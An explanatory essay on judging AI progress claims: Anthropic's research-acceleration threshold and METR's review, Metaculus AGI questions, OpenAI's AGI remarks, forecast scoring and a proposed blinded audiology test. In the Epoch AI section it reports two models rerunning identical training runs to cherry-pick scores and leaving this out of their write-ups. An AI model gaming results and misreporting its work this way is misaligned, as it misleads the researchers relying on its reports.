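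In early November Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to announce that it had done so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had based the decision on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", not on observations of current ones. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had judged in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

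Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this, since it covers progress that Anthropic observes or expects, and the 2024 wording already covered projected growth. Counting expected progress makes sense because a warning is of little use after the event. It also makes the decision nearly impossible for outsiders to check, because the evidence is the company's forecast about models the public has never seen.

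The consequences of the announcement are less clear. Under version 3.4, an outside reviewer must assess any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. A decision about the overall pace may not trigger that rule if no existing model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic also promises to delay development until it can make a strong safety argument, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

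### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence came five days before the announcement, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

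The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Index scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of two lies inside that interval, and on these figures alone the true ratio is about as likely to be above it as below.

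Other choices of method give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. The baseline also matters, because Version 3.4 requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress, not the average. If progress in the fastest stretch was 20 per cent quicker than in METR's baseline period, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

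A claim about the rate of progress also requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains. Capability has no natural unit, so combining the same scores differently could make progress across the same models appear to accelerate less or more. The index consists of well-specified tasks, so it has the same problems with construct validity as the benchmarks. An organisation could double its progress on such tasks while its progress on loosely defined research problems barely changed.

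METR relied more on evidence from inside the company to judge what caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that it depended on redacted material, and it published a table describing what was missing. Even the benchmark result depends on private data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the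 public models alone fit a single jump in early 2026 followed by a return to the old pace, but that the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published the day after METR's assessment and four days before Anthropic's announcement, that the company had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. The essay also explains why doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed, and the policy's own example helps to show this. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, effective computing power grows ninefold. Doubling that pace means 81-fold growth in a year. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithmic efficiency must grow 27-fold, which is three years'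 progress in one.

Cotra then assumes that new algorithms depend equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. With the same computing power, tripling the pace of discovery takes nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally, but the match is weaker evidence for the estimate than it looks, because the calculation could easily have given four or twenty, and people have been wrong even about whether AI was speeding them up.

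### Rediscovering a training method

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could carry out a whole research project. It asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a way of improving a trained language model (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). The standard was a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the paper on that method or had internet access, and each could use 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments.

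GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, or 35 per cent on a generous reading that ignores how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both systems also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above average, so a method with no effect can appear to improve performance. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its own.

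Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up. Neither matched the original, so they had difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

Epoch AI set a very high human standard in this test by choosing a successful published paper. Most researchers trying to invent a training method with the same resources would probably not match it either. A fairer baseline would be the number of failures among several researchers given the same task. A result on one task is also weak evidence about performance on others.

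Epoch AI's and METR's results are compatible because they bear on different parts of Anthropic's threshold. Epoch AI's test is evidence that these models could not replace the research staff, while METR's estimate concerns the pace of a company in which people choose the projects and models do much of the work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most benchmarks of AI research cover narrow tasks with easily checked answers, which may be where models speed people up most. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that models' AI research abilities are getting harder to measure.

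### Should developers set their own bars?

Critics object that developers write the thresholds, decide whether their models have reached them, and can change them when the result is inconvenient. They can point to Anthropic, which stopped using an entry-level researcher's ability as a threshold two weeks after admitting that it could hardly rule out that its models had reached that level. Anthropic also published only the reassuring side of a close call in August. METR criticized both of the company's 2026 reports on this risk.

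Like AI developers, professions revise their standards. The committee behind the American medical licensing examination, for example, reviews each pass mark every few years. Anthropic explains its revisions more fully than that committee does, but it sets thresholds for its own models and has a financial stake in the results. Members of the committee don't sit the examination or earn more if a particular candidate passes.

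Developers reply that nobody yet knows enough to write a precise threshold. Anthropic argues that it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a risk exists, and the short history of such tests supports this. If the company had permanently tied its 2023 policy to tasks that take an expert a few hours, models would have met the threshold long before they could speed up research much. A fixed threshold can also be too lenient. If Anthropic had required observed acceleration in current models, it would not have declared the threshold met in November.

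That decision is the best evidence that flexible wording can lead to a more cautious verdict, but it is not conclusive. The announcement appeared in a document for investors, some of whom may see faster progress as a reason to buy. METR had also already published an estimate of about two, which would have made a denial hard to defend.

Uncertainty is a better reason for flexible wording than for letting the developer interpret it. Anthropic largely accepts this. Its policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. For now, Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, subject to approval by a trust that helps govern the company, and METR needed Anthropic's permission to publish confidential information.

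## Forecast questions and the claim that general AI has arrived

Developers' safety thresholds mostly concern particular abilities, such as AI research or biology. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a broader threshold, roughly meaning AI that can do whatever intellectual work a person can. It has no agreed definition, so anyone forecasting or announcing its arrival first has to decide what would count. Some forecasters pick a few concrete tasks, some researchers define AGI by how a system's performance ranks against people's, and companies can simply declare that it has arrived.

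### Four tests from 2020

On Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events, people have been estimating since January 2020 when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four conditions that a typical college graduate could easily meet:

- Turing test: the system converses well enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges had to tell programs from people.
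- Winograd schemas: it gets at least 90 per cent right on questions such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big".
- SAT: it reaches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of this American college admissions test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SATs in its training data.
- Video game: it learns Montezuma's Revenge, released in 1984, from the screen alone, and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

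A single system has to do all of this and be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe what it sees in the game.

The question was still open in June 2026. That February, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a claim by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that only the video game condition remained unmet. Mollick said GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test condition, GPT-3 the Winograd schema condition and GPT-4 the SAT condition. Because he named a different system for each, his list doesn't show that any single system met all three.

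The separate claims are also weaker than they look. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had students and paid online participants chat by text with a person and a model for five minutes, then judge which was human. They picked GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time. Metaculus's administrators, however, had interpreted the Loebner contest's silver medal as requiring an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Such a judge could identify a model by asking for something that companies train their models to refuse, which would reveal nothing about its intelligence. The contest last ran in 2019, so someone has to decide whether another test is close enough.

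GPT-3 scored at most 78 per cent on WinoGrande, the question's example of a schema set, and GPT-4 scored 87.5. Current models would very likely pass 90, but developers have little reason to report results on a test that stopped distinguishing between leading models years ago.

GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT, well above the 600 required. But the model must also have been trained on fewer than ten SATs, a sensible guard against contamination that is almost impossible to verify. Practice SATs are all over the web and developers don't publish what they train on, so outsiders can't confirm that a leading model stayed under the limit.

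The video game tests how fast a system learns. Grace (2020) reported in *Atari early* that DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 standard Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge. But on the game it learned most slowly, Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames of experience, or more than 40 years of continuous play, whereas 100 hours of play is only 21.6 million frames. In 2022 DeepMind researchers cut the experience needed to 390 million frames, which is still about 1,800 hours.

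*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a post on a personal website, argues that GPT-3 and Agent57 had already settled the question in spirit in 2020. That was premature, since even GPT-3.5, two years later, scored only 590 on the SAT. The argument was much stronger by September 2026, because GPT-6 Astra had needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. A system that learns so quickly could probably explore 24 rooms within 100 hours if someone ran the test.

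Forecasters seem to have allowed for this gap between being able to pass and proving it. In late October 2025, their median date was 17 October 2027. By June 2026, it had moved eight months later, to 23 June 2028, although models had improved a great deal in that time. Many were probably predicting when someone would run all four tests and persuade the administrators, more than when a system would be able to pass.

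### The stricter question

A second Metaculus question omits the word "weakly". The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine. It must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems, and average 90 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, with at least 75 per cent in each subject.

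This version includes robotics, which most definitions of AGI leave out, so it could stay open long after AI has surpassed people at every kind of desk work. It also relies on benchmarks that contain errors. In 2024 Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues found errors in 57 per cent of the MMLU virology questions they analysed. Some were only unclear wording, but there were so many errors that a system that knew all of virology might still score below 75 per cent on the subject.

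The median date here has hardly moved. It was June 2033 in October 2025 and February 2033 in June 2026.

### Ranking a system among people

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks AI systems against people instead of naming tasks they must complete. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The framework rates breadth separately, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 at the lowest general level, "Emerging", which is about equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.

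These ranks won't go out of date the way a video game does, but they need a norm group, a defined set of people to compare against. "Skilled adults" means people who have the skill being tested, so for English prose the norm group is fluent, literate speakers. For law it might be recent graduates or practising lawyers. The choice affects the rank, as GPT-4's percentile on the bar examination was half as high against the strongest group as against the weakest.

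A system's level also depends on the rule for combining its scores on different tasks. Suppose a system is at the 99th percentile on seven tasks and the 30th on the other three. It is a Virtuoso if it must reach a level on most tasks, Competent if the level is based on its average percentile, 78, and below Competent if it must reach the level on every task. Morris and colleagues say "most" but leave open what proportion that is and whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory.

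The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, sets a higher bar. It defines a "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" as "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", but gives no number for "virtually". On a list of 1,000 tasks, the definition might allow ten exceptions or fifty. If it allowed fifty, a company could claim the milestone even if its system failed at the forty tasks that mattered most to customers. The count also depends on how the list divides work, since "running a research project" could be one task or forty.

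The word is useful, though, because if a definition required all cognitive tasks, one odd task could delay the verdict for years, as an Atari game has on Metaculus. Permitting exceptions is reasonable, but anyone testing the claim has to fix the list of tasks and the number of exceptions beforehand. AI Futures Project needs the definition more to mark a stage in a mathematical model than to judge real systems. The model mainly tracks how well AI can do AI research, and the group calls its conversion of that into general ability "very rough".

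Its definition of superintelligence requires the gap between the system and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, but it does not specify a unit for measuring those gaps. In chess, if the median professional is rated 2500 and the best player 2850, the system would need a rating of 3550 and would score about 98 per cent against the best player. Accountancy and medicine have no agreed scale for measuring either gap.

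Small differences in wording can change forecasts greatly. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for AGI was 2047 when it was defined as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 when it was defined as machines doing the same for every occupation. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so most of the 69-year difference must come from how people react to the wording.

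### A definition with money attached

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company has also used a looser definition, AI that is generally smarter than humans. For years, whether a system qualified had legal consequences, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it.

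In 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial measure, the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. An accountant could largely check that, but it measures commercial success rather than how capable a system is. A company could earn that much from a clever advertising system, or earn nothing from a system that surpassed every scientist because it gave the system away.

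A new agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft in October 2025 required a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Confirmation by the panel would have ended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft and some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, so each company had a reason to contest a doubtful decision. The companies didn't publish the criteria the panel would use. A later revision removed this trigger, and OpenAI could then talk about AGI without affecting the payments.

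### What Greg Brockman claimed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes The New Stack's account of the press briefing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", then closed with "Welcome to the AGI era."

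Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes Brockman as saying "I think we're there" while leaving readers to decide for themselves. According to a Chinese summary by 卜, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛*, Brockman said in an interview recorded before the launch (Thompson, 2026, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*) that he expected AI to cross most people's threshold for AGI with the previous model, Astra or the next one. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds a prediction that in a couple of years people would look back and date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

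So Brockman gave a personal opinion that AGI had arrived and made a looser claim about an era. He did not formally declare AGI on the company's behalf or say that Astra had passed a particular test. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, makes the same distinction and compares the claim to dating the smartphone era from the first smartphone. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had also said "AGI has arrived". A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither he nor Brockman had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

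Even so, Astra was a serious candidate. It scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 59.3 per cent on *Agents' Last Exam*, for which nobody has published a human score. On ARC-AGI-3 it scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. The benchmark's operator had warned that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, but AGI Society notes that a stronger internal model produced the solution and Astra only formalised and checked it. Crediting Astra with it would repeat the mistake in Mollick's list.

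The charter's definition concerns economically valuable work, but EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks. A high score would have been the most relevant figure the company could offer, though it wouldn't have settled whether Astra met the definition, because GDPval leaves out physical work.

Siegler calls AGI a marketing term. That seems too dismissive of a model with these results, but the remarks carried little risk for OpenAI and gave critics nothing definite to check. Metaculus forecasters had given a 1 per cent chance that a major developer would claim AGI during 2025. If the question had covered 2026, its administrators would have had to decide whether a company's president saying "I think we're there" counted as a claim by the company.

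### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school pupils six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth seven points, and roughly the top tenth of contestants win gold. In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, looked for a prediction on which they differed and settled on whether an AI would reach gold level in any contest from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this less than an 8 per cent chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*).

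Yudkowsky and Christiano took the conditions of their bet from an existing challenge, which required developers to release the system as open source before the contest. Yudkowsky called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and predicted only that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. In a later comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the same event, Christiano said the bet should depend on whether an AI built before the contest could get gold.

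In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level score. The company said its model had worked within the human time limits, without tools or internet, and had written its proofs in ordinary language (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold that year. Neither system was open source, so the original challenge, read literally, would have resolved to "no". But both men had already explained what they meant, the market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed it.

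Christiano had been more confident about a second prediction, giving an AI only a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem. To prevent arguments, the post defined "hardest" in advance as usually problem 6, but problem 3 if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That exception applied in 2024, when DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed, but not problem 3. In 2025 problem 6 counted as the hardest, and neither company's model solved it. Christiano was therefore right both times, though in 2024 only because of a rule that many people would say had picked the wrong problem.

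Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a probability of 16%, twice Christiano's 8%, so the result earned him one bit of credit (log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1). If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit (log₂(0.92/0.84)). On a simple calculation, an observer who had trusted the two equally should afterwards trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Commenters thought that was too large a change for one event that each man had considered for a few hours at most, and Christiano largely agreed.

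The comparison also doesn't show how much the result should have surprised them both. A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored about 1.6 bits better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano had written in 2022 that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and his probability of a very rapid takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. Because he published those numbers before the result, readers could see how the outcome ought to change his views and ask whether it had.

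### Scoring eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, did the same exercise on a larger scale, for the author's own forecasts and other people's. These are some of the predictions for the end of 2026:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
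| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters have excellent records of predicting world events, but they and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

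Todd's five formal forecasts included numbers and dates, so the size and direction of each error were clear. Three were inside the stated range or on course to be, and the other two were much too low. When Todd reviewed some informal predictions from March 2025, he could say only that "about three" were on track and "three or four" were too slow.

Scoring the forecasts also helped Todd find the causes of errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, and many of Todd's forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also mistakenly treated percentage points as equal steps. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark is about as large an advance as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, and much larger than one from 10 to 12 per cent. On the ability scale of item response theory, these three rises are about 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2 units.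 Todd says that correcting these mistakes made later forecasts more accurate.

FrontierMath's designers corrected the test between Todd's forecast and the 94 per cent score, so the two refer to different versions of it. The corrections raised scores, but by far too little to explain the forecast's 62-point error.

Other reviews have graded different forecasts and reached different conclusions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median answers to a survey about the end of 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected a score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7, but their forecast for a cybersecurity benchmark was 20 points too low. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the public predictions it considers loudest and had settled five by September 2026. The prediction of an Olympiad gold medal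 came true. The other four were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

These results are more consistent than they first appear, because prominent predictions often come from company leaders, whom Todd also found too optimistic, and the survey looked only a year ahead. The largest error Todd reports is in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes 21 months later. Todd had given a 7 per cent chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

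## How to write a dated test that an expert-level claim could fail

Christiano and Yudkowsky could settle their Olympiad bet because its date, tasks and pass mark came from an existing contest. Most professions have no such contest, so anyone who claims that "by 31 December 2027 an AI system matches top experts in audiology" has to design one.

Audiology, the diagnosis and treatment of hearing and balance problems, suits a test because much of the work ends in a written assessment that colleagues can judge. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports a small blinded evaluation in which the AI scored higher than human audiologists in 107 of 115 paired ratings. But the cases were simulated and all the ratings came from four people, so a claim about top experts needs real patients and many more participants.

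### Patients, experts and working conditions

The task in the proposed test is to assess an adult on a first visit to a hearing clinic and write down the likely cause of the problem, how urgent it is and what to do next. Organisers pick 120 clinics at random and take ten consecutive consenting patients from each, so nobody can select unusually instructive cases.

"Top" has to become a number too, and here it means the best tenth. Some 1,200 experienced volunteers assess old cases in which scans or surgery later confirmed the cause, and the 120 with the best scores take part, one for each clinic. (They are the best tenth of those willing to volunteer, who may differ from the profession as a whole.)

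The patients visit between February and April 2028, after developers have frozen their systems, so no training data can include their cases. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose a similar separation, in which organisers keep even the type of task secret until every entry is frozen. They cite a newly written set of school arithmetic problems on which some models' accuracy was up to 13 per cent lower than on the familiar set it imitated. An audiology test can't hide the type of task, but it doesn't need to, because a system presented as expert in a profession should be prepared for that profession's ordinary work.

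The expert and the AI system start with the same referral note and routine measurements, and each has an hour. Each may send the clinic up to ten questions or requests for further tests, which staff handle without knowing who asked. The expert may use any reference source except an AI model. The system may use the internet but no human help, and its running costs may not exceed the expert's fee.

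### Blind grading and appeals

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) shows the basic precautions for comparing AI systems with one another. The researchers hid the vendors' names, formatted all answers identically, placed them at random as A or B, and discarded ratings made in under ten seconds. When one of the writers is a person, length and style can also reveal which answer is the machine's, so both sides must use the same headings and at most 400 words.

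Three audiologists, ranked just below the top 120, grade each pair of assessments. Each grader chooses the assessment they would rather have the patient's treatment based on, or calls a tie. The majority decides, and if all three give different verdicts, the result is a tie. The graders then guess which assessment came from the AI, and the organisers publish how often the guesses were right.

Either side may appeal up to 60 results, but only on the ground that the graders overlooked a fact in the patient's file. An independent audiologist acts for the experts. Three new graders judge each appeal without knowing which side made it. If only the developer could appeal, it would gain from every lost case that a second panel happened to judge differently.

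### Showing that a system is close enough

An ordinary significance test is the wrong way to test a claim of equality, because a very small study rarely finds a significant difference. A developer whose system won 8 of 20 comparisons with experts could advertise that it did not differ significantly from them.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the developer. Researchers first set a margin, the largest shortfall they will accept, and then have to show that the true shortfall is smaller. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia, with a margin of 8 percentage points. The outcomes differed by 0.1 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −3.8 to 3.9. The whole interval lay inside the margin, so the trial showed non-inferiority.

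In the audiology test, the system's win rate is its share of comparisons won, with ties counting as half. Equal performance gives 50 per cent. The margin is 5 points, so the system has to show that its true win rate is above 45 per cent. With n independent comparisons and a win rate w near one half, the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is about

w − 1.645 × √(0.25/n).

If the system wins half of 400 comparisons, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points and the lower bound is 50 − 4.1, or 45.9 per cent, so the claim passes. Ties would make the standard error slightly smaller. The system that won 8 of 20 would have a lower bound of about 22 per cent and fail badly.

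With this rule, a system whose true win rate is only 45 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing. A draft of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) allows 2.5 per cent. Under that stricter rule, the bound would be 45.1 per cent and the claim would barely pass.

### Why ten cases from one clinic count for less

The 400 comparisons are independent only if each has its own expert and its own clinic. If 40 experts each assess ten patients, an unusually good expert lowers the system's results in all ten comparisons, so the results within each group are correlated. For groups of m comparisons with a correlation of ρ between any two in a group, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

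For groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 400 comparisons provide as much information as about 210 independent ones. The standard error rises to 3.4 points and the lower bound falls to 44.3 per cent, so the same 50 per cent win rate now fails.

An analyst who overlooked the groups would have reported a standard error 27 per cent too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 per cent too small. Nobody knows the correlation in advance, so analysts estimate its effect from the results. *evalci* (2026), a software library, does this by drawing whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculating the score each time. The spread of the recalculated scores gives the standard error.

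With 40 experts and 400 cases, a system exactly as good as the experts would pass the test only 42 per cent of the time. Giving each expert more patients would help little, because the effective sample could never exceed 40/0.1, or 400. Adding experts helps much more, so the test uses 120. Their 1,200 cases are equivalent to about 632 independent ones, and an equally good system would then pass about 81 per cent of the time.

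### Could the graders tell good work from ordinary work?

If the graders picked winners at random, every system would have a true win rate of 50 per cent. A useless system would then pass a test of 400 cases about 64 per cent of the time and a test of 1,200 about 97 per cent of the time, so a larger sample makes the problem worse. The European Medicines Agency warns of the same danger in drug trials, where careless work makes two treatments look more alike than they are and so helps a non-inferiority claim. The agency calls a trial's ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity".

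Drug researchers can check this by adding a placebo group, and the audiology test does it by adding ordinary audiologists. Forty volunteers with middling scores assess 400 of the same patients, and graders compare their work with the top experts' without knowing which is which. The lower confidence bound on the top experts' win rate must be at least 60 per cent, which requires an observed win rate of about 65 per cent.

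This check also justifies the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines a margin as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice, but sets its own at 2 points because that was the smallest difference its data could resolve. The European Medicines Agency considers it bad practice to choose a margin because it is achievable. If ordinary audiologists win at most 40 per cent of comparisons with top ones, they fall at least 10 points short of an even split, and a 5-point margin gives up at most half of that gap. If they won 46 per cent, they would be within the margin and could pass as top experts in a large enough test.

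The design requires roughly 7,600 hours of audiologists' time, mostly to screen volunteers, at four hours per volunteer. At $100 an hour, that costs $760,000, a modest sum for a company that wants to sell the system to hospitals.

### Fixing the rules before the results

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, the method and the planned analysis before collecting the data, so that researchers can't try several analyses and report the one they like. With an existing language model, the data are always available, so a developer can try dozens of prompts in an afternoon and then preregister the one that worked best.

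Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to the analysis before the model exists and using the first eligible model released afterwards. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on two tasks designed so that any effect would be false. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, the effect disappeared on the next model nearly three-quarters of the time. In their preregistered trial, it disappeared in six of seven cases. They advise making the eligibility rules precise enough for a stranger to decide whether a new model qualifies.

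The audiology organisers publish their rules and analysis code by 30 June 2027, along with a hash of the files, a short string that changes if anyone alters a character. Developers must freeze their systems by midnight UTC on 31 December 2027. The claim is therefore about systems that existed on that date, although the verdict comes six months later.

Each developer may enter one system, and the organisers enter three leading public models, so the test goes ahead even if no company takes part. A qualifying round in January, using different patients, selects one system for the final. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, is stricter about repeated attempts, because every audit that starts uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if nobody finishes it.

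### Pass, fail, no result and void

| Outcome | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The system's lower bound is above 45%, and the graders preferred top experts to ordinary ones as required | The registered claim stands |
| Fail | The graders passed the check, but the system's bound is 45% or lower | The claim was not shown by its date, and a new one needs a new date |
| No result | The graders failed the check, or fewer than 100 of the 120 groups are complete | The organisers draw no conclusion about the system |
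| Void | Someone saw patients' files early, revealed the writers' identities or changed a rule after voting began | The organisers discard the votes and repeat the test once, with new patients and the same frozen systems |

A system that fails isn't necessarily worse than the experts. If it won half of the comparisons and its lower bound was 44.3 per cent, its upper bound would be 55.7 per cent, so it could also be better. The organisers publish both bounds.

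The rules must also stop a developer from escaping a likely defeat. A crash or a late answer counts as a loss for the system. If an expert drops out, a reserve takes over, because a free win would bias the result in the system's favour. A breach by the developer counts as a fail, since a company expecting to lose could otherwise leak a file to get another try. A developer that registers the claim "better than top experts" and fails to show it can't switch to "as good as" afterwards. The European Medicines Agency rarely accepts that kind of change in drug trials.

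Forecasting platforms have long dealt with questions that nobody can settle. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them. It also warns against questions with no clear way to resolve to "no". In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8 per cent. In a sample of 100 of their own machine-written questions, three needed annulling because the necessary data were unavailable. The audiology organisers therefore recruit reserve clinics.

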